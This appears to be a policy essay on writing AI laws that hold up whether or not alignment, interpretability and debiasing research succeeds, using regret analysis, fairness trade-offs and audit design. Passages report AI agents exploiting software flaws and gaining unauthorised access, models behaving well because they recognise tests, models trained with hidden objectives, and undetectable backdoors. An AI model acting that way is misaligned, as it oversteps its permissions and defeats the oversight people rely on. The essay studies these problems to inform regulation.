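# Writing AI regulation that works whether or not alignment research succeeds

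## Why rules about AI depend on research whose outcome is unknown

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on technical methods that researchers are still developing. A parliament that orders companies to remove bias from a hiring system, or to make sure that a person can understand what an AI system is doing, assumes that a way to do it will exist by the time the order applies. Nobody knows whether the methods will be good enough by then. Legislators therefore have to ask what a rule will do if the research succeeds, what it will do if the research fails, and whether one text can work in both cases.

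Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Kolt, a legal scholar who wrote in 2024 about rare and extreme risks from AI, distinguishes two ways alignment can fail. Suppose an operator tells an AI system to cut the energy use of water treatment plants. If the operator specifies the goal badly, the system might stop powering the plants. Even if the operator specifies the goal well, the system might learn to shut plants down when no human notices.

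Interpretability methods examine the internal workings of a model, the trained core of an AI system, to find out why it behaves as it does. Training produces those workings by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers. What the model has learned is spread across these numbers, so an engineer cannot look up the line of code responsible for an answer. Debiasing methods reduce unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. For instance, an engineer may change the examples the system learns from or adjust its scores afterwards.

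A technical fix is a method that a rule relies on to remove a risk, as debiasing would, or to reveal it, as interpretability would. Somebody would still have to act on a risk that interpretability revealed. Neither alignment nor interpretability was dependable at the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that researchers had no reliable way to make a system behave as its developers intended, and often could not trace how a given input led to a given answer.

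### A screener and an agent

Suppose an employer with four thousand applications for forty jobs buys a system to rank them, trained on records of people the employer hired before. If past managers marked down applicants who had taken years out to raise children, the system will tend to do the same. Deleting the column for sex won't fix this, because a gap in employment carries much of the same information. The technical fix is debiasing. The harm falls on many people a little at a time, and most of them never learn why they heard nothing back. But anyone who collects the results by group can eventually find the pattern, and the employer can stop using the system.

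Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and most laws define them by the amount of computing used to train them. A company might run one as an autonomous agent, giving it access to company servers and email, telling it to keep a customer database working, and letting it act for days without asking anyone. The agent might do something nobody wanted while pursuing that goal. This has happened. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law by the research organisation GovAI, lists models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

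Testing the agent before release helps less than one would hope because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models can now more often distinguish tests from real use. The technical fix is interpretability. If engineers could read the reasons for the agent's good behaviour, they would know whether to expect it to continue after the test. A failure here may be sudden and irreversible.

### How the dependence gets into a law

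The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the ones they identify. This wording does not establish that such measures exist.

Suppose none of these tools works well on the applicant screener. A court could read the duty as requiring only a best effort with poor tools, in which case biased screeners would legally stay on the market. It could also read the duty as requiring the result, in which case nobody could lawfully sell a screener. Because the clause allows both readings, the court would have to decide whether to permit the product or ban it.

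Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, refers to the interpretation tools that are available. Many of those tools cannot reliably find bias, according to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), which warns of "fairwashing", in which a tool leads researchers to believe that a biased model is unbiased. Compliance is also hard to check. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turned the Act's technical duties into 43 criteria that a computer can check. It concluded that existing tools could not verify the duties for generative systems, which produce text or images, and that nobody could verify them without first converting the Act's open-ended wording into explicit numbers.

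*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warned that policymakers often lacked the technical tools to carry out their proposals. The EU has since postponed its rules for a list of high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were missing, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### The parts of a rule

Breaking a rule into parts makes it easier to find where it depends on an assumption about how research will turn out. The entries below are invented, and each would be much longer in a real statute.

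| Part | What it settles | Applicant screener | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which fact switches the duty on or off | An employer ranks more than 500 applicants a year by machine | A model exceeds a set amount of training compute and can act without approval |
| Duty | What somebody must do | Test the rankings for unjustified group differences and correct them | Show from the model's internal workings why it follows instructions |
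| Default | What the law requires or permits when nobody acts or the evidence is unclear | A person reads every application | The agent asks a person before each consequential step |
| Expiry | When the rule ends unless somebody renews it | Five years | Three years |
| Power to amend | Who may change the rule, and how far | The regulator may replace the statistical test | The regulator may tighten the approval step, but only parliament may drop it |

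A legislator can write a rule in any row of the table that relies on a technical fix that may not arrive. The duty in the screener column depends on correction being possible. The three-year expiry date for the agent depends on interpretability having matured by then or, if it has not, on parliament paying attention.

The default deserves the closest reading because it applies for as long as the research stays inconclusive, which could be a long time. If the screener's duty kept its wording but its default were reversed, employers could go on using the system while experts argued about the test, and applicants would be unprotected if debiasing worked less well than hoped. Under the default in the table, the same uncertainty costs employers money and leaves applicants roughly where they were before the system was introduced.

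### Two dilemmas about timing

Governments struggled to regulate technologies they did not yet understand long before AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this problem in 1980. He argued that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control is expensive and slow because people have built their work and investments around the technology. For example, an employer that has dismissed its recruiters and uses AI to screen applications cannot quickly go back to having people read them.

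Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers quote the dilemma far more often than they use Collingridge's answer to it. He advised decision-makers to stop trying to foresee everything and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He also recommended keeping several technical options available so that none becomes indispensable. Where nobody can say in advance what a remedy would cost, he favored the option with low fixed costs, since less is lost if it proves to be a mistake.

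The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed risks better when they understood the causal mechanism well, even if the technology was new, and worse when the technology's capabilities were diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI looks like a clear case of the harder kind, while the applicant screener, which has one job and output that can be counted, is closer to the easier kind.

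Recent reports on AI policy describe an "evidence dilemma". In Bengio and colleagues' version, AI systems change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Collingridge worried about a technology becoming entrenched, and the evidence dilemma adds the risk that a bad rule does too.

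One response is to write rules that produce evidence. GovAI describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks governments for reporting systems, arguing that the reports would help safety research.

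Both dilemmas concern ignorance about harm. When a rule relies on a technical fix, legislators also do not know whether the fix will exist. A legislator may have ample proof that screeners discriminate and still have no idea whether debiasing will work. More reports of harm would strengthen the case for acting, but the legislator would not know which of the available rules to choose.

### Regret as the measure

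A rule is sensible whether or not the fix works if the legislator would have little cause to regret it in either case. Requiring the rule to be the best one in both cases would be too strict, because usually no such rule exists.

Decision theorists have made this exact. The regret of a rule in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best rule for that future:

regret = loss under this rule − smallest loss under any available rule

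Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace the minimax-regret criterion to a 1951 book review by the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought it too pessimistic to judge every choice by its worst outcome alone. The criterion selects the option whose largest regret across all possible futures is smallest. Collingridge had a similar idea when he asked how much worse a mistaken decision is than the correct one.

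Climate researchers use the criterion on a large scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 models from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them, and ranked each candidate by its largest regret across a range of futures. The ranking favoured faster emissions cuts.

Three rules could govern the applicant screener. The first relies on the fix and lets employers use the system as long as the supplier applies debiasing. The second is a permanent restriction that requires a person to decide on every application. The third is conditional. A person decides until debiasing has passed a public test, after which the machine may decide, but the restriction returns if later results are bad. The losses below are invented, in arbitrary units, and lower is better.

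| Rule | Loss if the fix works | Loss if the fix fails | Regret if it works | Regret if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the fix | 1 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Permanent restriction | 8 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Conditional | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the fix works, the smallest possible loss is 1, so the three regrets are 1 − 1 = 0, 8 − 1 = 7 and 3 − 1 = 2. If it fails, the smallest possible loss is 3, and the regrets are 12 − 3 = 9, 3 − 3 = 0 and 4 − 3 = 1. The conditional rule's largest regret is therefore 2, compared with 9 and 7 for the other two.

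Some readers will distrust a criterion that ignores probabilities. Let p be the probability that the fix works. The expected losses are then:

- relies on the fix: p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 11p
- permanent restriction: 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p
- conditional: 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p

The conditional rule beats reliance when 4 − p < 12 − 11p, or p < 0.8, and it beats the permanent restriction when 4 − p < 3 + 5p, or p > 1/6. So a legislator with these losses can choose the conditional rule without a good forecast of the research. They only need to believe that the chance of success is between about 17% and 80%, and people who disagree sharply about debiasing could all accept that.

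### Is a hedged rule a weak rule?

One objection is that a law designed to suit every future may be a compromise that does little in any of them. The table seems to support this objection, since the conditional rule comes first in neither column.

But a hedge is worth adopting only if it is nearly as good in each future as a rule made for that future. If the conditional rule had losses of 7 and 11, as might happen if its "restriction" were a disclosure form and its "permission" came with years of paperwork, its regrets would be 6 and 8. The permanent restriction would then have the smaller maximum regret, at 7. This weaker conditional rule would also not have the lowest expected loss at any value of p.

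Drafting can achieve this, because a conditional rule can set different requirements for different outcomes. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, proposes statutes that work like decision trees, with separate provisions for each way AI might turn out, and wants legislators to consider outright bans on certain models. For the agent, the provisions that apply if interpretability research fails could forbid unsupervised operation. Kolt draws on finance to recommend spreading regulation over strategies that are unlikely to fail together. The audit of the screener and its debiasing, for example, would fail together if both relied on the same flawed measure of fairness.

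The complaint still has some force in politics. A severe branch is easy to enact while it is hypothetical. Once thousands of employers depend on the screener, the restriction will be harder to bring back than it would have been to keep, and legislators will hear objections. The 4 in the table is based on the assumption that someone will actually bring the restriction back.

### What the table leaves out

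This kind of calculation handles catastrophe badly. Suppose that relying on interpretability for the agent costs 1,000 instead of 12 if interpretability fails. Reliance then beats the conditional rule only when the chance of success exceeds 99.8%. That strongly favors the conditional rule, unless the rule itself might let the same disaster through. If it has a 1% chance of doing so, its expected loss if interpretability fails rises from 4 to about 14, its regret rises to about 11, and the permanent restriction comes out ahead. The ranking now depends on the figure of 1,000, and nobody has a defensible figure for a loss that cannot be reversed. Kolt recommends that regulators put extra weight on worst cases, which seems right, but does not say how much.

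*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an economics paper, gives firmer guidance on irreversible steps. It models a developer who wants to go further than the regulator would like, learns privately about the dangers, and makes progress that nobody can undo. A tax that rises with development can perform arbitrarily badly, because each period without an accident makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue where a regulator with the same belief would stop. The rule with the best guaranteed result lets the developer proceed freely up to a hard limit and no further. If the regulator is also learning, the limit should move with the regulator's beliefs and nothing else. For the agent, this suggests a strict default that the developer's own assurances cannot lift.

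The table also depends on whose losses it counts. Employers, applicants and the public would fill it in differently, and Dominitz and Manski say plainly that decision theory takes the scale of welfare as given. Someone who thinks human review is cheap might put the permanent restriction's loss when the fix works at 2 instead of 8. Its regrets would then be 1 and 0, making it the best choice. People may also disagree about whether the fix has worked. Deman (2026) argues that the AI Act treats bias as a technical property of products and is ill-suited to discrimination as a legal concept, so a screener could pass engineers' tests for bias and still be ruled discriminatory in court.

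Finally, research rarely succeeds or fails outright. Debiasing might work for women but not for older applicants, or work for a year and then decay as the pool of applicants changes. An analyst can add columns for such cases but has to think of them beforehand, since the method compares only the futures on the list. It is especially serious to omit a future in which debiasing passes the public test but does not work in practice. In that future, the conditional rule lifts its restriction, as the reliant rule would, and both lose 12, compared with 3 for the permanent restriction. Including it raises the conditional rule's largest regret from 2 to 9, so the permanent restriction, still at 7, becomes the safer choice.

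## How a law could tell whether interpretability or debiasing works

The conditional rule for the applicant screener is only as good as the public test that lifts the restriction. Researchers have not agreed on what such a test would measure for interpretability. They have plenty of measures for debiasing, but some contradict each other and providers can game others. A regulator writing the test in December 2026 would need to know what each fix can do so far and how far to trust the experiments behind it.

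### What researchers can read inside a model

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers. Their simplest tool is a probe, a formula that scores text based on the model's activations. To build one that detects deception, a researcher records activations from texts in which the model is deceiving someone and texts in which it is honest, then fits a formula that separates the two. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, did this for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, but they still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

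A probe finds only what somebody thought to label, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders to try to list every concept the model represents. A single number in the activations usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so they train a second network to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of patterns, called features. They name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, then check the name by suppressing or amplifying the feature and watching what the model does. They can sometimes reconstruct the route from a question to its answer by following which features influence which others. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced such routes through a Claude model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

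Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe weaknesses in their own field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Many experiments use small models or study how a model predicts a single next word, although people use models to write whole documents. On AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a language model, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) often beat the interpretability methods. Even at a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them not practical enough.

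Developers have nevertheless started using these tools before release. While assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during training and found some that responded to fake or suspicious material. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. It seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, which the operator of an autonomous agent would want to know.

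Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The successful teams searched the training data as well as the activations, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The design is still useful to a regulator because the researchers knew the concealed aim and could check the teams' answers against it.

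### Why a clean result proves little

Researchers who find a feature that makes an agent hide its actions can suppress it and show the effect, but if they find no such feature, they may have missed it. Their dictionary of features leaves part of the model's activations unexplained, and they name features from the texts they have, so they may never see a mechanism that activates only in rare circumstances. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can give certain kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything similar, but the proof means no efficient inspection can be guaranteed to find backdoors in every model.

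Testing the model's behaviour also has limits. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction r of cases, the chance that n tests in a row find no misbehaviour is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, a regulator can be 95% confident only that the agent misbehaves less than 0.03% of the time. An agent that takes a million actions a day could still misbehave 300 times a day. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is false if the model can recognise a test.

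How much a clean interpretability result should lower a regulator's estimate of danger depends on the method's sensitivity, meaning how often it finds a hidden mechanism when one is present. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides something dangerous, and the method raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models. If its sensitivity is 80%, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.855), or about 2.3%. If its sensitivity is 30%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 7.6%. Nobody knows the sensitivity for hidden mechanisms that arise in ordinary training.

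This gap appears throughout the outside reviews of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes it designed adversarially, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

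In October, three staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

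METR had raised similar doubts before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in Anthropic's evaluations, and there too METR agreed that risk was low partly because capabilities were limited. METR's (2026) review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was.

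The independent reviewers who agreed that the risk was low relied mostly on what the models could not yet do, but a legislator could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that alignment methods work. Their reason for reassurance will disappear as models improve. Anthropic's own rating of the misalignment risk rose from "very low" in its first risk report to "low" in its second, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. A regulator also can't count on other means of oversight becoming easier. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents, including how much of their reasoning is visible, are weakening.

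### Debiasing in hiring experiments

Debiasing is easier to test than interpretability because anyone can count a résumé screener's outputs. In the usual experiment, researchers give a model the same résumé under different names. Since nothing else changes, the name must have caused any difference in the result.

The size and direction of the bias vary between experiments. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank documents by relevance, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five well-known chat models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities.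 Women scored higher than comparable men, and Black men scored lower than comparable candidates. At a given cut-off, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructing models not to discriminate, which earlier work had suggested was enough, prevented bias in simple experimental settings but stopped working once they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

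They then edited the models' internal representations, in three steps:

1. They ran the model on text that signalled different races and genders and recorded its activations.
2. They compared the average activations of the groups, which gave them a direction in the activations that tracked race and another that tracked gender.
3. Whenever the model assessed a candidate, they reset the activations along those directions to a neutral midpoint, so that the later layers received the same value for everyone.

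The gap in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, and the models lost little general ability. The directions came from simple artificial data, but the edit worked on the realistic hiring prompts too. This is about the strongest evidence there is for debiasing, and it comes from interpretability research.

An experiment that changes only the name on a résumé cannot detect an applicant screener that marks down employment gaps, because both versions contain the same gap. The debiasing edit also requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it to open models but not to the commercial ones they had tested. An employer who rents a model over the internet could not apply it either. The models in one study favoured White men while those in another favoured Black women, so a correction that suits one model could be useless or harmful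 in another.

### A conflict that better engineering cannot remove

Even if debiasing worked perfectly on as many measures as engineers could satisfy at once, a legislature would still have to decide which ones.

Take a screener that recommends some applicants and rejects the rest. Let p be the share of a group's applicants who are suitable for the job, known as the base rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable applicants whom the screener rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it recommends. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, pointed out that these quantities cannot vary freely:

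false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and the screener has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 800 |
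| Unsuitable and recommended | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 50% | 20% |

A recommendation is equally reliable in both groups, and suitable applicants have the same chance of being recommended. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B. An engineer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by recommending 160 of its unsuitable applicants, but then only half of group B's recommendations would be correct, and employers would have a reason to distrust them. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8 would mean rejecting 400 of its 500 suitable applicants.

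Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three fairness conditions. A given score should mean the same chance of success in every group, the average score of suitable people should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of unsuitable people. All three can hold only if the groups have the same proportion of suitable people or the predictions are perfect.

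Better predictions reduce the conflict. With a PPV of 0.98 and an FNR of 0.02, the false positive rates are 2% and 0.5%, and few people would sue over the difference. But the ratio is still four to one, and hiring tools are far less accurate than that.

A more serious objection is that the base rates of 50% and 20% may record discrimination more than ability, if "suitable" means "the kind of person past managers promoted". A legislature that believes this has good grounds to require equal rates of recommendation, which the screener in the table fails badly, while one that trusts the figures might prefer equal PPV. In either case, a law that requires suppliers to correct bias has to name the measure, because a supplier left to choose will pick the one its product already passes.

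### What a maturity test needs

A maturity test is how a regulator decides whether a technical fix works well enough for the law to rely on it. No formal standard for frontier models was ready for a statute to cite. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described plans to work out best practice with developers that "could later inform formal technical standards", and AISI added that it was not trying to impose requirements. The entries below use invented numbers to show how a regulator might test a fix without a formal standard.

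| Requirement | Debiasing, for the applicant screener | Interpretability, for the autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Named claim | Among equally qualified applicants, recommendation rates by sex and race differ by less than two percentage points | The method finds hidden mechanisms for deceiving the operator in models of this type |
| Error rates | A screener outside the limit passes less than 5% of the time | The method finds all of 59 planted mechanisms, with false alarms on at most 5% of clean models |
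| Independent replication | A laboratory that the supplier does not pay repeats the test on fresh applications | Two outside teams repeat it with access to the model's internals |
| Resistance to gaming | The test data are secret, and every attempt counts | Auditors do not know which models carry planted mechanisms, and developers may not train against the method |
| New models | Repeat after every update | Repeat on each new model before it can operate unsupervised |

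Specifying the claim to be tested is difficult. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that people are discussing how to audit AI companies even though the companies make no standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims come closer than most, but a regulator can't reject a heading such as "somewhat unlikely" unless it has a number attached. Orgad and colleagues offer researchers a checklist that a regulator could borrow from. It covers whether a method solves a specific problem, beats standard alternatives such as prompting, holds up in different settings, and leaves the model's other abilities intact. The law should include the comparison with alternatives, because a regulator has no reason to require editing a model's activations if a plain instruction works as well.

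Regulators can estimate the error rates by planting defects in models. Suppose the statute fails any interpretability method that misses at least 5% of hidden mechanisms. A method that misses exactly 5% would find all of 59 planted mechanisms with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so requiring a method to find all 59 limits the chance of passing one that should fail to about 5%. The test would be expensive, since Marks and colleagues built only one model with a planted defect for their trial. It also covers only defects that people designed, and training may produce others that are harder to find. Drug regulators face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, the early measurements they accept in place of the outcome that matters.

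Replication requires access, which companies currently control. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it asked for no redactions. The next month METR had far more access, for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted material that it thought could help other developers. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the data. A statute could let a regulator and a second team see everything in confidence. A second review is worth having. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but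 found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Somebody must also understand the evidence well enough to sign the certificate. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that AI can now write safety documents that read well even if no one understands them. They propose that the official who decides should state what they do and do not understand, and show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have worked out what such checks might look like but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

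A certificate should cover one method on one model. AISI notes in its *Technical primer* (December 2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. Interpretability has the same weakness, since a dictionary of features describes the model that produced it. Safeguards can also lapse between models. According to the blogger who read Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not spotted earlier, in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

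### Which fairness measures providers can game

Providers know more about their models than regulators do, and they want to pass. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, worked out which requirements a regulator can enforce when it sees only a system's results. They wanted a rule that keeps every non-compliant provider out of the market and lets every compliant one in. They proved that such a rule exists only if mixing failing systems always produces another failing system. (In mathematical terms, the set of failing results must be closed and convex.)

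Suppose a law requires at least 70% accuracy for whichever group fares worse. Screener X judges 90% of men and 60% of women correctly, and screener Y judges 60% of men and 90% of women correctly, so both fail. If the supplier sends each application to X or Y with equal probability, accuracy is 75% for both groups and the product passes, although neither screener has improved.

Half of the women are still assessed by a system that is wrong about 40% of women, and the law was supposed to remove that system from the market. This is a problem even though women as a group get 75% accuracy, which may make some readers feel that the supplier has done nothing wrong.

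A provider can pass tests of worst-group accuracy, and of many measures of fairness between subgroups, by mixing systems that would each fail. Checklists are usually vulnerable too, because a mixture of two systems that each fail a different item can pass both items. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues gave a regulator a list of three forbidden patterns of results. A provider that mixed the three equally produced a pattern that matched none of them, and it got a licence. A regulator that tested against every possible mixture of the three refused the provider a licence.

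Suppliers can't get around a threshold on average accuracy by mixing systems. If the law weights men and women equally, X and Y both score 75%, and so does any mixture of them. But X now passes a 70% threshold on its own even though it errs on 40% of women, so the law misses the difference between groups that it was meant to catch. The alternative is to keep the worst-group measure and forbid every mixture of failing systems, which Singh and colleagues show will shut out some honest providers. Either option is a policy choice that a legislature should make openly.

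Singh and colleagues also suggest making providers bet on their own compliance. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and earns it back only if the incoming evidence favours it, so a provider that knows its system is bad expects to lose money. They tested this on image classifiers that distinguished land birds from water birds, using training photographs in which 95% of the water birds appeared against water. With a fee of 15 and earnings capped at 250, a classifier trained to avoid relying on the background reached the cap, while an ordinary one did not recover its fee. The scheme assumes that providers weigh the fee rationally against the licence. A company that cares more about being first to market might pay the fee even if it expects to lose money.

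A cruder way to game a test is to take it repeatedly. If a biased screener has a 5% chance of passing and the supplier may submit ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Cotra describes a subtler version of the problem for alignment benchmarks, where outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

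### The cost of certifying a fix that failed

The applicant screener example shows how much loss these errors can cause. Under the conditional rule, the loss is 3 if debiasing works and 4 if it fails and the regulator recognises the failure. Let q be the probability that the regulator certifies a fix that has failed, in which case the loss is 12. The expected loss when debiasing fails is therefore 4(1 − q) + 12q = 4 + 8q.

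If p now stands for the probability that debiasing works, the conditional rule beats the permanent restriction when

3p + (4 + 8q)(1 − p) < 8p + 3(1 − p), which means p > (1 + 8q)/(6 + 8q)

The same method shows that relying on the fix becomes better than the conditional rule at p = (8 − 8q)/(10 − 8q).

| Chance of certifying a failed fix (q) | Conditional rule beats permanent restriction if p is above | Conditional rule beats reliance if p is below |
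|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 26% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 58% | 50% |

At q = 0.25 the threshold is 37.5%, so a legislator needs more than twice as much confidence in debiasing as with a perfect test. When q is above about 0.68, the conditional rule is never the best of the three. The supplier with ten attempts raises q to 0.40 and the threshold to about 46%, so limiting resubmissions is one of the easiest improvements a drafter can make.

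A stricter test will sometimes refuse a fix that works. People then go on reading applications, and the loss is 8 instead of 3. A wrong refusal therefore adds 5 to the loss, while a wrong certificate adds 8. Suppose a strict test certifies only 5% of failed fixes but refuses 40% of working ones. The conditional rule then beats the permanent restriction when p is above 32%. With a lax test that certifies 25% of failed fixes and never refuses a working one, p must be above 37.5%. The strict test is slightly better by this measure, although suppliers would keep objecting to it.

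A wrong certificate does far more harm in the case of the autonomous agent. If it causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 12, the threshold becomes (1 + 996q)/(6 + 996q). A perfect score on 59 planted mechanisms holds q to about 5%, which would justify the conditional rule only for a legislator who was already 91% sure that interpretability works. Raising the number to 90 lowers q to 1% and the threshold to 69%, as long as the mechanisms that auditors plant are as hard to find as those that arise in training.

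## What to require: a technique, a result, a process or an explanation

Once a legislature knows how to test a technical fix, it still has to decide what companies must do. It can order the supplier of an applicant screener to use a particular technique, achieve a particular result, follow a process for managing risk, or keep up with the "state of the art", whatever that turns out to be. These four duties lead to similar products while alignment research goes well and differ most when it goes badly.

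In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe the steps a company takes, performance-based rules the outcome, and management-based rules how the company plans. A state-of-the-art clause, which ties the required level to what the field has achieved so far, can apply at any stage. The sample duties below are invented.

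| Kind of duty | Applicant screener | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The supplier shall neutralise the model's internal representations of race and sex before it ranks anyone | The developer shall scan the model with a sparse autoencoder before release |
| Result | Among equally qualified applicants, recommendation rates by race and sex shall differ by less than two percentage points | The agent shall take no consequential step that its operator has not authorised |
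| Process | The supplier shall list the ways the screener could discriminate, set a limit for each, and act when a limit is exceeded | The developer shall list the ways the agent could cause serious harm, adopt a control for each, and follow its own plan |
| Moving standard | The supplier shall reduce bias as far as the state of the art allows | The developer shall check the agent's reasons with state-of-the-art methods |

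### Techniques and results

Karvonen and Marks tested the screener technique in the table. If it works, inspectors only need to confirm that the supplier used it. But suppliers have little reason to look for anything better, which Coglianese and Lazer consider a general drawback of technology-based rules. If the technique fails, a supplier that uses it still complies with the law and keeps selling a biased screener. Likewise, the agent's developer can run the scan and release the model even though the tool missed something. In the earlier regret table, requiring a technique is the rule that relies on the fix, with a loss of 12 when the fix fails.

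A rule can safely name a technique that already works. For example, "A person shall approve each consequential step" prescribes a technique that may be slow and expensive, but nobody has to invent anything to comply with it.

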